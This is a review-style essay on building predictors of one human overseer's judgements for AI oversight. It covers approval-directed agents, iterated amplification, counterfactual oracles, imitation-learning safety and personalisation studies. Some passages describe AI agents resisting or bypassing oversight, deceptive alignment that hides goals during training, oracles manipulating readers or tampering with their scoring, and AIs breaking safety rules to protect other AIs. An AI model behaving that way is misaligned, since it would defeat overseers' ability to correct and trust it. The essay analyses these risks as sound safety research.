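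Until then, he gives two reasons not to let the chance of heads fall to zero. The first is that a person who heard from the machine very rarely would forget what they were supposed to do. This is easy to prevent in a warehouse with thousands of machines, where one person can stay in practice by reviewing a few decisions a day. The more serious reason is that the predictor needs data. A sophisticated predictor could work with very little, since anyone who has heard the overseer say "please be careful with those boxes" can guess what she thinks of a plan that involves dropping them. A weak one might need many of her judgements about boxes, though similar machines could share them.

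Since nobody is waiting, the overseer can think for much longer than someone who has to approve each step. Christiano suggests that the overseer could even be a whole democracy, though with a few practical difficulties.

He makes different claims for strong and weak predictors. With a strong predictor, mistakes are rare, and the loop may work better than asking the person each time, because it can predict what she would say after careful thought, when she would only have had time to answer quickly. Any failure must then be either a wrong prediction or something she would have allowed herself.

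Christiano concedes that a weak predictor will make mistakes that a human overseer would have caught, but he claims that its failures won't come from having different preferences from hers. This seems too generous, because if a predictor underestimates how much the lead minds wasting computing time, it will waste that time just as an agent that didn't mind would.

Even a weak predictor might make better decisions than a human in a hurry. Christiano suggests testing this by recording the circumstances of a quick decision, letting people deliberate about it at length afterwards, and checking whether the machine or the person who had to decide quickly came closer to their conclusion. He thinks a system that passed this test would meet the most common human rights objections to autonomous weapons, although he worries more that such weapons would make killing cheap and safe for the killer.

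None of this helps if the system's goals lead it to resist oversight. A flexible system with such goals would have many opportunities to bypass the human. The predictor is one more part that could fail, though Christiano considers it a minor addition to a long list. He also points out that the loop makes it practical to oversee the detailed steps a system might take to escape control.

### Choosing the action she would rate highest

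In *Approval directed agents*, also on Arbital, Christiano has the forecast determine the action, whereas in the loop it is one input to a decision. He imagines an overseer called Hugh and an agent called Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action after thinking about it at length, then takes the one with the highest expected rating.

Hugh's ability to recognise good decisions limits how good Arthur's can be. In chess, Arthur would make the moves that Hugh thinks are good, and would never play a brilliant move that Hugh would mistake for a blunder. Christiano still likes the idea because Hugh's judgements are hypothetical. Arthur predicts what Hugh would say after hours of thought, with assistants and powerful computers to help him, so the real Hugh doesn't need to be there. The hypothetical Hugh can also judge steps that are too small and numerous for any real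 person to judge, such as which line of play Arthur should examine next.

Christiano expects an agent that acts on a person's predicted approval to fail more gently than one that pursues a goal, because an agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error from anyone who would correct it. In his example, Arthur is the agent and Hugh is the person whose approval it predicts. If Hugh is apathetic and rates everything superficially, Arthur does sloppy work and somebody soon notices, unless Hugh has approved of hiding it.

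However, an agent that looks for the action with the highest forecast will tend to find actions that Hugh would overrate, as well as actions whose forecasts are too high (the over-optimisation that also occurs with reward models). Christiano's answer to the first problem is to make Arthur's internal steps depend on approval too. Arthur then wouldn't search for Hugh's mistakes, because Hugh wouldn't approve of the search. At some level, though, Arthur has to run ordinary instructions and rules of thumb without asking what Hugh would think, or he would never finish. Christiano thinks the most important open question is whether anyone can build an intelligent agent of this kind without goals developing inside it.

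Hugh also has to rate actions in the right way. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing if he drives across it, and Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh always rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so Arthur crosses, risking his passengers' lives to save a few minutes.

Christiano recommends two remedies. Hugh should rate actions on what Arthur knew at the time, and mark him down for crossing a bridge that he had not checked. Hugh's ratings should also reflect how much is at stake. If he gives a needless detour 0.995 and reserves 0 for driving into the river, the detour has an expected rating of just over 0.995 and Arthur takes it. Similarly, if the research lead gives a wasted afternoon and a wasted month the same low grade, agents that follow forecasts of her grades will treat them as equally bad.

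Christiano would also have Hugh insist that Arthur sometimes ask him in high-stakes cases even when Arthur thinks he already knows the answer, since Arthur may be mistaken. Christiano would also keep Hugh's imagined deliberation short. If Hugh thought about a question for a thousand years, he might stop caring about the real world or decide that he was living in a simulation. A few hours of thought at his desk on a normal day should not have such strange results, and would be easier to predict.

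### Repeating the substitution

Approval direction limits the agent to what its overseer can recognise, so a better overseer would help. Iterated distillation and amplification is an attempt to build one from the original person and predictions of that person.

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) write Amplify^H(X) for the combination of a person, H, and several copies of a model, X. In the amplification step, the person breaks a question into smaller questions, the copies answer those, and the person puts the answers together. In the distillation step, X learns to predict the combination's answer without the intermediate work. The person then works with copies of the improved X, which gives better answers for the next version to learn from. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes the simplest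 form as continually training a model, M, to imitate a human who has access to M.

In the first round X is useless and the research lead ignores it, so X learns only what she can do alone. She might then split grading a plan into checking the controls, comparing the pilot with earlier results and estimating the cost. Once X can do each of these about as well as she can, she can spend her half hour weighing its reports. The next version of X learns to predict these better grades. If she divides every question into three and the process goes five levels deep, the final forecast predicts the result of 364 sessions of her work.

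Christiano and colleagues tried this on five artificial problems. In one, a rule sends each of 64 items to another item, and the question is where an item ends up after up to 63 applications of the rule. Splitting the question up means finding where the item is halfway through, then going the same distance again from there.

They also trained a predictor, H′, to take over the human's part so that they rarely had to consult H. Because H′ only had to learn which smaller questions H would ask and how H would combine the answers, it needed far fewer examples than a model that had to learn the whole task. Training H′ took between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to H, depending on the problem, whereas ordinary training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. Amplification learned almost as fast as ordinary training, though it needed somewhat more training and about twice as much computing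 per question.

However, H was a program that the researchers had written to split up each problem correctly, not a human. They acknowledge that the experiment provides no evidence about whether people can break interesting real tasks into pieces, or whether a model could learn how they do it. It does show that the training can be stable when the target keeps changing, at least when a short program takes the place of the person being predicted.

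### Approval without amplification

Steven Byrnes thinks amplification will never produce a really powerful AI, but he wants to keep approval direction. He explains why in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026), using a distinction from Abram Demski. If developers reward an agent for the human's verdict on the results, deceiving the human is a good way to earn the reward. An approval-directed agent judges a plan by what the human would think of it now, so a plan to brainwash the supervisor gets a terrible rating because the supervisor has not yet been brainwashed.

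Byrnes sees two difficulties. First, an agent may consider billions or trillions of plans, so a learned substitute has to rate them in the supervisor's place, and somebody has to decide what happens when the two disagree. Second, the substitute is limited by what the supervisor knows. An AI inventing new nanotechnology might consider "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances" (a term Byrnes made up), and an accurate imitation of the supervisor could not judge whether they were worth exploring.

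Byrnes doesn't claim to solve either problem, but he argues that people already work a little like this. In his example, Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty, and Alex is proud of being honest himself. Alex would love to have Hugh's praise, but imagining how appalled Hugh would be keeps him from wanting to get it by trickery. Sometimes other motives are stronger and Alex cheats anyway, but Byrnes only needs to show that this kind of restraint is possible, since that suggests approval direction is compatible with general intelligence.

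One reader replied by asking what would correct the imagined approval if it drifted away from what is actually good. Nothing in the analogy would, because Alex can admire a dead person or a cartoon character, who will never tell him he has misread them. The biased coin would at least show an agent where it had misread its supervisor, though not where the supervisor was wrong.

### Would a good imitation of a human be safe?

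All these schemes put an imitation of a human somewhere near the controls of a powerful system. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that the imitation itself is unlikely to kill everyone. Their argument is short:

1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity.
2. Very few humans who did so would accept human extinction.
3. An AI that took control of humanity and then let it die out would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of any human, and easy to tell apart from one.
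4. A highly advanced AI that learns by imitating humans will probably imitate them well.
5. So such an AI probably won't cause human extinction.

Most of the objections are that something inside a good imitator could take it over. Cohen and Hutter trace one of these to Eliezer Yudkowsky. To predict well, the imitator has to decide what to pay attention to and which thoughts to think, so part of it would have the goal of predicting accurately. That part would try to control the world first, because doing so helps with almost any goal. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part has no reason to think it can affect the world. In its experience, its choices have only ever affected a calculation that ended when the prediction came out. The theory that they affect only the calculation is simpler than the theory that they also affect the Earth, and explains the past just as well.

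Yudkowsky has also argued that an imitator of people who make plans must be able to plan. Cohen and Hutter accept this but don't think it is dangerous. They argue that the imitator only needs to plan as people do, a bit lazily, rather than with every resource in the universe. They add that a plan inside a computer does nothing until something carries it out. For example, a subroutine can work out which emails would get a factory built, without those emails being sent.

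David Krueger objects that an imitator might learn to "achieve X" by any means available, because that is a simpler description of behaviour than "achieve X the way a human would". Cohen and Hutter answer that the imitator has to fit all its data, which include many people who didn't seize power to make sure they finished their work. An AI clever enough to seize power should be able to tell the two descriptions apart.

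Two of the objections are more exotic. Gwern Branwen imagined a model that infers it is in a story about a superintelligence and acts as that character would. Cohen and Hutter reply that the model would be imitating the story's human author, who doesn't know how to take over the world. Christiano suggested that a predictor might consider the hypothesis that aliens are producing its data and will later insert false data for their own ends. If the predictor gave this hypothesis enough weight, it would forecast the false data and so do what the aliens wanted. Cohen and Hutter reply that the aliens only make the explanation more complicated, because they would still have to pick out our world and the right place in it.

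Cohen and Hutter spend longest on the objection of deceptive alignment, which they adapt from work by Evan Hubinger and colleagues on a different kind of training. In this scenario, part of the network has its own goals. It imitates humans perfectly during training so that training won't change it, then acts on its goals once people start to use the system. Cohen and Hutter doubt that such a part would come to believe in a world that continues after each calculation. They also argue that training would gradually remove it. Another part of the network must be working out what a human would do, and the deceptive part only lets that work go ahead, which would happen without it. Training should therefore put the deceptive part of the network to better use. They admit that this argument isn't conclusive and that it depends on how future networks are built.

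Their case is fairly persuasive, but only for the narrow claim about extinction. A faithful imitator might still do lesser harm, since plenty of humans lie, steal and protect their friends from justified punishment. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that imitation of human drives could explain why some current AI systems break safety rules to protect other AIs. It describes a different design, Scientist AI, which estimates how likely events are and is meant to avoid picking up human drives. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proves an upper limit on the chance that training this design yields a dangerous predictor. The limit depends on quantities that should be small in practice, but most of the tests that would confirm this have not been done yet.

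Premise 4 is also weaker for an imitator that is good but not excellent. Wei Dai asks whether an approximate forecast of a human might amount to an accurate forecast of something human-like that has non-human values (*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, 2019).

The schemes in this section do more than imitate. In the counterfactual loop, the imitation judges actions that another system may have proposed. An approval-directed agent searches for whatever the imitation would rate highest, and no human in the training data has ever been the target of such a search. Amplification imitates a person helped by hundreds of copies of herself, and there are no examples of what such a person would do. Cohen and Hutter say their conclusion doesn't extend to agents trained to plan over long periods and to be as competent as possible.

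### Forecasts that change the answer

If the research lead sees a forecast of 80 before she reads a plan, she may well grade the plan higher than she would have otherwise. If the developers then reward the predictor for matching her grades, it can do well by learning which forecasts she tends to go along with.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) study the general version of this problem in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. They use "oracle" to mean an AI that can only answer questions. If an oracle is rewarded when its answers come true, it has an incentive to give self-fulfilling answers, or answers that persuade people to release it.

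Their counterfactual oracle earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Occasionally, at random, an "erasure" hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system waits to see what happens in the world and scores the answer against it. The rest of the time, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero before anyone looks. If F is the quantity in question and o is the oracle's answer, the reward is

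R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, and S is a scoring rule that is highest on average when o is the expected value of F. The squared error with a minus sign in front, −(F − o)², is one such rule. The oracle does best by reporting what it expects F to be if nobody reads the answer. It gains nothing by manipulating its readers, because it never earns a reward when it has any.

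Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. So if a company was going to make 6 and people saw a prediction of 6, it made 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. The only public prediction that would have come true for this company is 10.5, since 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The network's error fell to zero for the hidden predictions, but its public predictions stayed too low.

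According to Dai, the counterfactual loop is the same idea applied to a human's answers. An erasure corresponds to the coin coming up heads. The research lead must therefore not see the forecasts when she grades the plans that the coin selects, but she can otherwise see everything the predictor was given.

Keeping the forecasts from her may be harder than it sounds. If a second group has its own predictor of the same lead and shows her its forecasts, her grades will follow those, however carefully the first group hides its own. For this reason, Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure. One reply to Dai extends the worry to oracles that belong to different people, which could learn from each other's published answers. Another reply, from Alex Turner, points out that a physical machine has to calculate the score, and that a capable enough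 oracle might tamper with it.

In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) raises a more basic objection. Anyone who asks a question intends to read the answer, so an answer based on the assumption that nobody will read it describes the wrong situation. But if the oracle must give an answer that stays true once people have read it, several answers may qualify. A start-up might have a 10% chance of success if the oracle announces 10%, and a 90% chance if it announces 90%, so the oracle's choice of announcement would determine the company's chances. Heitzig proposes that the oracle instead report a range set by a fixed rule, which leaves it no choice. In simple cases, the range runs from what would happen with no information to the point where repeated announcements settle down. For the start-up, that would be from 6% to 10.5%.

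People who use a predictor of one person usually want the answer that person would give without having read the forecast. The agents need to know what the lead would think of a plan on her own, and they can act on the forecast without telling her. Heitzig's objection applies to questions about what she will do after hearing the forecast, such as whether she will still be funding the project next year.

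### One mistake in a hundred

A predictor that influences nobody will still be wrong sometimes. Suppose that it makes the wrong call 1% of the time, and that its errors are independent. The chance of at least one error in n decisions is

1 − 0.99^n

which is 10% for 10 decisions, 63% for 100 and 87% for 200. At the pace of Anthropic's agents, one agent gets through 200 decisions in under five hours.

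The damage from errors depends on whether the decisions are separate or part of the same project. If the 200 decisions are grades for separate plans, two will be wrong on average, which is probably fewer than the lead would get wrong in a hurry. If they are steps in one project and any error ruins it, only 13% of projects will succeed. For 90% to succeed, the predictor could be wrong at most about once in 1,900 decisions.

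Few projects are that fragile. If step 40 was a mistake and its effects are visible at step 41, the lead would object at step 41, and a good predictor will forecast the objection. But the mistake may also have led to an unfamiliar situation, where the predictor is less accurate and more likely to make another mistake. The coin gives some protection because it picks cases from the agents' actual work, so the predictor can learn from the lead's answers about problems that earlier errors caused. A predictor that had learned only from tidy examples would not have seen those answers.

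Amplification has the same problem, because each answer depends on several others. In the experiment by Christiano and colleagues, the model was slightly less accurate at each extra level, since it needed several correct answers from the level below. It still learned, but the problems were only about six levels deep and the splitting rules were correct. H could also return a question mark when the smaller answers contradicted each other, which stopped some errors from spreading upwards. In the lead's case, with five levels and three questions at each split, if each session had a 1% chance of error, there would be only a 2.6% chance that all 364 were free of mistakes. She and any predictor that replaced her would have to be good at noticing when a report from below didn't make sense.

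Real errors aren't independent either. A predictor that misjudges a plan with a certain kind of flaw will probably misjudge the next plan with that flaw too. At the same 1% error rate, more projects will therefore have no errors, and a few will have many. Every agent that relies on the predictor will also make the same mistake, whereas ten human reviewers would probably have made different mistakes and might have caught each other's.

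## How a predictor of one person is built

A group that wants a predictor of its research lead can start with the plans she has graded, the comments she has written and any rules she has stated. It can put this material into a language model's prompt, train a model on it, or use it to fit a few parameters in a model that has learned from many people's answers. The group can combine these methods, but they need different amounts of data from her and fail in different ways.

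### Putting the record in a prompt

Prompting needs no training. The developers paste the record into a general language model's prompt, add a new plan and ask what grade she would give it. A dozen graded plans are enough to start with. The developers can also interview her about what she looks for, as some builders of "digital twins" do, and her answers can cover situations that haven't come up yet. But people can't always describe how they judge, so her past grades are a useful check on what she says.

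A short record of a person's judgements fits many explanations. If she marked down three long plans with weak controls, she may dislike length, weak controls or both. When the record doesn't show which, the model will tend to predict what most people would think, so its predictions reflect the pooled judgement that it was supposed to replace.

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) tested prompting on simulated people. Each person liked or disliked 13 features of a response, such as its length or number of adverbs, and chose between responses accordingly. Given ten of a person's choices, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro predicted that person's other choices no better than chance. A model with a few fitted weights per person was right about 70% of the time.

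This was a hard test for a language model. The simulated tastes were random, so knowledge of real people didn't help. Ten choices between two responses have only 1,024 possible outcomes, too few to tell apart the 8,192 possible users. Both language models date from 2024. A current model with several hundred of the lead's graded plans in its prompt might do much better.

When people state their own rules, they may leave out things that matter to them. PRISM, a dataset of conversations between language models and about 1,500 people from 75 countries, includes instructions that the participants wrote for their ideal chatbot. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) found that responses written under these instructions beat ordinary ones 62% of the time, while responses fitted to five of a person's choices won 77% of the time. However,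 a language model, not the participants, judged the responses.

A model can also work out the rules from examples. Shashidhar, Chinta and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Human Preference Learning*, had a large model draft emails, reviews and articles, compare each draft with what the person had written, and describe the differences as rules. A small model learned to produce such rules for new pieces, and these were added to the large model's prompt. In this test of writing style, human judges preferred the results to those from prompting with a few examples in 73% of comparisons. The equivalent for the lead would be to compare a generic model's grades with hers and write down what explains the differences. This might work less well if her reasons don't show in the grades.

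### Training on the person's answers

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's parameters until its outputs match her grades. It can pick up patterns that nobody could put into words, and it isn't limited by the length of a prompt. But a language model has billions of parameters and she has supplied a few hundred grades, so the model can match them by memorising the plans she graded and then do badly on new ones.

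In simulations by Shenfeld and colleagues, a separate reward model for each person needed about 25 times as many answers as a shared model to reach the same accuracy. If a shared model needed 20 of the lead's answers, a separate one would need about 500 by that ratio. That is far too many to ask of someone using a chatbot, but a person who grades 40 plans a week as part of her job would produce them in about three months of normal work. Fine-tuning is therefore a more realistic option for a professional overseer than most research on personalisation suggests.

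Shashidhar and colleagues also fine-tuned a small model directly on people's writing, and human judges preferred the version with rules in 92% of comparisons. In interviews, the judges said the fine-tuned model often made up important information. A predictor that imitates the lead's written comments could similarly invent a flaw in a plan, though one that outputs only a grade can't.

### A few weights per person

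A compromise is to split the predictor into a large part that everyone shares and a small part for each person. The shared part turns a plan x into a short list of features, φ(x), and the person's part is a list of weights, w. As in Lang and Forré's method, her score for the plan is

r(x) = w · φ(x)

and, by the same formula as in an ordinary reward model, the chance that she prefers plan a to plan b is

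P(prefers a to b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w · (φ(a) − φ(b))))

If everyone had the same weights, this would be a pooled model again.

Suppose there are two features, soundness and brevity. Plan a is sound but long, with features (0.9, 0.2), and plan b is less sound but short, with features (0.6, 0.9). Someone with weights (2, 1) scores plan a at 2.0 and plan b at 2.1, so the chance that they prefer a is 47.5%. Someone who cares more about soundness and less about brevity, with weights (3, 0.5), scores them at 2.8 and 2.25, so the chance is 63%.

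To fit the weights, the developers start from a guess and adjust it after each choice. Suppose the guess for the lead is (2, 1) and she picks plan a, which the model thought slightly unlikely. With a step size of 1, the adjustment is the forecasting error times the difference in features:

(1 − 0.475) × (0.3, −0.7) ≈ (0.16, −0.37)

Her weights become about (2.16, 0.63), and the forecast for the same pair rises to 55%. The update raises the soundness weight and lowers the brevity weight because a single choice doesn't show whether the first was too low or the second too high. Asking her to compare two plans of the same length would help to separate these possibilities.

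A predictor needs fewer questions if they are chosen carefully. Shenfeld and colleagues ask about the pair for which the prediction could change most, given what is still uncertain about the person's weights. Fifteen questions chosen this way were as useful as more than 40 random ones.

Once the features are fixed, finding the weights is standard logistic regression, so the fitting can't get stuck in a local optimum. Getting the features is harder. *FaST* (2025) first discovers a set of features and uses a fixed model to score each one, then fits a person's weights from a questionnaire. Barreto and colleagues instead learn the features from many people's choices while fitting everyone's weights. They then freeze the features, so only the weights need to be fitted for a new person.

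The training data have to record who made each choice. Barreto and colleagues fitted only the last layer of a pooled model to each new user, and the result did no better than the original pooled model. They also derived a limit on the gap between performance in training and performance on new people. Adding raters lowers this limit, but with a fixed number of raters it never falls to zero, however many answers each one gives. For a fixed number of answers, it is therefore best to collect one from each of many people. This is difficult for the research lead's group, because few people are qualified to grade its plans.

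A more serious problem with using this method for experts is that they often notice different things from other people. In the example, the two people agree about how sound each plan is and differ only in how much they care about soundness. If the soundness feature comes from raters who can't spot a bad control, the model will miss it too, however much weight it gives soundness when predicting the lead's judgements. The method needs training data from other people who notice what she does.

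### An early version: jury learning

The idea of predicting individual raters' judgements is older than today's chatbots. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) used a dataset of 107,620 social media comments, which 17,280 people had rated for toxicity from 0 to 4. Each comment had five ratings, and each person had rated at least 20 comments. When the researchers reduced the ratings to toxic or not toxic, raters disagreed with each other 36% of the time.

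The model combined the text of the comment, the annotator's demographic groups and the annotator's identity. Its forecasts were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a pooled model. A version with the groups but not the identities was off by 0.81, so most of the improvement came from including identities. The pooled model was also much worse for some groups than others, with an average error of 1.12 for Black annotators and 0.87 for white annotators. The individual model's errors were 0.65 and 0.60.

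Gordon and colleagues wanted to let the people who run a website choose a "jury" of annotators, whose predicted ratings would decide what counts as toxic. In their trial, the juries that online moderators chose changed 14% of the verdicts. They warned that a model that fills gaps in a person's data using similar people can rely on them too heavily and erase that person's unusual views. Their model could predict ratings only for people already in its training data.

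A predictor of a new person needs some of that person's own answers, because demographic information can't replace them. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) fine-tuned language models on individual annotators' ratings and tested them on people who weren't in the training data. Adding those people's demographic details made almost no difference.

### How much personal weights help

Two recent studies measured how much a few answers from a new person improve predictions over those of a pooled model. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses shared features and personal weights as described above. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) does the same but also trains the starting weights, so that a small adjustment takes them close to any new person's. Both studies used PRISM and a dataset in which 40 paid workers chose between summaries of Reddit posts. In the table, accuracy is how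 often the model picked the response that a new person preferred, and guessing would score 50%.

| Study | Data | Answers from each worker in training | Answers from each new person | Pooled model | Personal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bose and colleagues | Reddit summaries | 100 | 50 | 60.0% | 66.2% |
| Bose and colleagues | Reddit summaries | 150 | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| Bose and colleagues | PRISM | about 4 | about 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |
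| Cai and colleagues | Reddit summaries | 100 | 50 | 67.8% | 69.6% |
| Cai and colleagues | Reddit summaries | 150 | 50 | 68.2% | 69.8% |
| Cai and colleagues | PRISM | about 3 conversations | about 3 conversations | 64.2% | 65.2% |

The two studies report very different results for the same method on the same dataset, PRISM. Bose and colleagues report a gain of ten points from about four answers, which would be remarkable. When Cai and colleagues ran the method, it scored 63.1% for new people, slightly below their pooled model. Researchers usually put more effort into tuning their own method than a rival's, so the lower score doesn't prove the original result wrong, but it is a reason not to rely on it.

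Some of the other gains also look smaller when examined closely. In the Reddit experiment by Bose and colleagues, most of the advantage disappeared when each training worker supplied 50 more answers, which suggests that the pooled model had just had too little data. Cai and colleagues got their best results by building on a newer reward model than the one they used for most of the competing methods. With the older model, their gain for new people was 0.7 points on PRISM and 1.2 points on Reddit at 100 answers per training worker.

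A predictor with good average accuracy can also be useless for some people. For the worst-served tenth of people in PRISM, accuracy was about 38% even with the method that Cai and colleagues designed to help them. Each person had only a few conversations in the test, so some would have ended up in the bottom tenth through bad luck, and the predictor may not be worse than guessing for this group.

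Results with simulated people are better. Barreto and colleagues found that about 30 choices were enough to fit a new user well. Bose and colleagues tested simulated users who each had one of ten very different tastes, or a taste close to one of them, and personal weights raised accuracy from 86.4% to 93.3%. When the users' tastes were more alike, accuracy rose from 93.1% to 96.1%. A smaller gain is expected there, since a pooled model is already right about people who agree with the majority. Personal weights might therefore improve predictions more for the research lead than they did for the Reddit workers, if her group chose her because she judges plans differently from most people.

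In a small test with real people, Shenfeld and colleagues fitted weights to 15 choices from each of 28 volunteers. In 15 more comparisons, the volunteers preferred responses tailored to them over GPT-4o's usual ones 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%. This shows that the weights were useful for writing responses people liked, but it doesn't measure how accurately the model would predict their choices between other responses.

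### The case for a narrow domain

A predictor has less to learn in a narrow domain. Each consideration that can affect the lead's answers needs a weight, and the developers need enough answers to estimate it. Grading experiment plans may involve only a handful of considerations, while predicting all her decisions at work would add hiring, budgets and arguments between colleagues. With 40 answers per person, Shenfeld and colleagues found little benefit in using more than six features, and Cai and colleagues found little in using more than two. People in these datasets may differ in only a few ways, or the researchers may have had too few answers to detect other differences.

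New questions in a narrow domain also tend to resemble old ones. If the lead has graded 50 plans that compare two training methods, the predictor can grade another from what she said about similar plans, without a general theory of her values.

The error rate is also easier to estimate for a single kind of decision. Suppose she checks 100 randomly chosen forecasts about plans of that kind and disagrees with 10. The true error rate is probably between 5% and 18%. If the 100 checks covered ten kinds of decision, with ten checks and one error for each, the rate for any one kind could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

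One drawback is that a group must build a new predictor, and collect new answers from the lead, for every domain. This would be wasteful if her judgement in one domain were a good guide to her judgement in another.

Most evidence on how far a person's preferences carry over from one area to another comes from shopping and chatbots. *Multi-TAP* (2026) found that online shoppers who bought expensive products in one category often didn't do so in others. For some pairs of electronics categories, including car equipment and GPS devices, only about 31% of shoppers kept the same tendency. These categories seem similar, so it is risky to judge by intuition whether a preference will carry over.

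*Learning to Adapt Cross-Domain Preferences via Meta-LoRA for LLM Personalization* (2026) adapted a language model to each user from five examples and tested its replies on subjects outside those examples. The replies' win rate was about six points lower than on familiar subjects. This drop was 47.9% smaller than the comparison method's, which implies that the comparison method's win rate fell by about 11.5 points.

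Other results are more favourable to broad predictors. *Mirroring Users* (2025) trained simulated users on one group of domains and tested them on another. They did much better than the untrained model in nearly every domain and beat GPT-5 in several, including groceries and books. They generally did worse than simulators trained on every domain, especially for news and music. The gains in new domains may come from learning how people in general make choices, which would carry over even if one person's tastes didn't. *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization* (2026) found that a written summary of a user's preferences, drawn from their choices in a recommendation system, could help to personalise a chatbot for the same user, though it describes some of the improvements as modest.

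None of these studies looked at the same expert making different kinds of professional judgement. They give the group little reason to trust that a predictor of the lead's plan grades can also rank job applicants as she would, at least until she has checked some of its rankings.

### A plan that raises a new question

A question can be within the predictor's domain and still be unfamiliar. For example, an agent might propose training a model on customers' support emails, which contain names and medical details. This is an experiment plan, so the predictor is supposed to grade it, but none of the plans in the lead's record involved personal data.

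The plan is sound (0.9) and fairly short (0.8). With weights of 3 for soundness and 0.5 for brevity, it scores 3.1, ahead of plan a at 2.8. It would score the same if the emails contained no personal details. Refitting the weights wouldn't help, because no combination of soundness and brevity measures privacy.

The shared model might have a privacy feature if other people in its training data cared about privacy. But the plans in the lead's record wouldn't differ in this feature, so her answers couldn't show how much weight she gives it, just as the vault owner's scores couldn't show her view of tampering until she noticed some. The weight would stay at its starting value, which could be zero or close to other people's average. Shenfeld and colleagues' method for choosing questions would mark this plan as uncertain, because her answers give no information about that weight. If the model had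 no privacy feature, the plan would look ordinary.

A prompted language model would probably detect the personal data, because its general training covered privacy. But unless the lead had mentioned privacy in an interview or a rule, its forecast of her judgement would be a guess based on what people in her position usually think. A fine-tuned model's response is harder to predict. Training on her grades might leave its general knowledge of privacy intact, or it might make the model respond only to the quality of the experiment.

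The group would do better to define the domain by the considerations the lead's record covers than by document type. A plan that uses personal data would then be outside the domain, and the agents would have to ask her about it. This works only if somebody thinks of privacy in advance or the system detects that the plan is unusual. Her answer would also give the predictor its first evidence of how much she cares about privacy.

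## How closely one person's answers can be predicted

A predictor that matches someone's answers 68% of the time could be excellent or nearly useless, depending on how often that person would give the same answers if asked again and how accurate a forecast would be without any information about them. Researchers have tested such predictors on thousands of people, mostly with surveys.

### Four measures

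Raw agreement is the share of questions on which the forecast matches the person's answer. For answers on a scale, researchers usually give partial credit. They divide the size of the miss by the range of the scale and subtract the result from 1. If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the forecast is 6, the agreement is 1 − 1/6, or 83%. Partial credit makes scores look high, and even random answers can get around 60%.

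The normalised score is raw agreement divided by the person's self-consistency, which is how often she gives the same answer when asked the same question again. A third measure is the gain over predicting the answer that most people give.

Suppose the research lead sorts plans into "run", "revise" and "reject". When she sorts the same plans again a few weeks later, she repeats her own verdict 80% of the time. The predictor matches her verdicts 68% of the time, and her colleagues' most common verdict matches them 62% of the time. Dividing by her 80% self-agreement gives normalised scores of 0.85 for the predictor and 0.775 for her colleagues. The 0.85 overstates how well the predictor captures her individual judgement, because knowing her adds only six points of raw agreement, a third of the 18 points between her colleagues' 62% and her own 80%.

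The last measure is the correlation across people on one question. It shows whether the people who gave higher answers were also predicted to give higher answers. A forecast that is the same for everyone gets no credit, however close it is to the average answer.

Forecasts can correlate better with people's answers without getting any closer to them. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, give the example of two similar people who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Forecasts of 3 for both are off by one point each. Forecasts of 3 and 5 are off by the same amount but put the two people in the right order.

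Some studies instead calculate a correlation across questions for each person, which tends to be much higher. Nearly everybody gives high answers to some questions, so a forecast of the average person's answers will correlate well with almost anyone's.

### Why self-consistency is not the limit

A predictor could match someone's next answer more closely than her own last answer does, because her last answer contains some noise, such as the effect of a bad mood or a careless reading, that the predictor doesn't have to reproduce.

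Suppose each answer is the sum of a stable part and some noise, and that the noise is different each time. If the answers have a variance of 1, the stable part might account for 0.64 and the noise for 0.36. Two answers to the same question have only the stable part in common, so their correlation is 0.64, which is called the reliability. A predictor that forecast the stable part perfectly would have a higher correlation with the next answer:

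0.64 / (√0.64 × √1) = √0.64 = 0.80

The difference arises because each of her answers contains noise, so comparing two of them involves more noise than comparing one with a noise-free forecast.

Something similar happens with raw agreement. Suppose she gives one of two possible answers to a question 89% of the time. Two of her answers to it will match about 80% of the time (0.89² + 0.11²), but a predictor that always picks her more common answer will be right 89% of the time. If all her questions were like this, a predictor with 68% agreement would have reached 76% of the highest possible agreement, not 85%.

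She might instead be completely firm on 60% of questions and choose at random between two answers on the other 40%. She would still repeat herself 80% of the time, but no predictor could do better than 80%. The normalised score is the same in both cases, so it can't show how much room there is for improvement. Measured self-consistency is also only an estimate. People who remember their earlier answers will look more consistent than they are, and some who give a new answer have really changed their minds.

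### Interviews with a thousand people

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on current issues. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, filled in a personality questionnaire and played economic games for real money. They repeated these tasks two weeks later.

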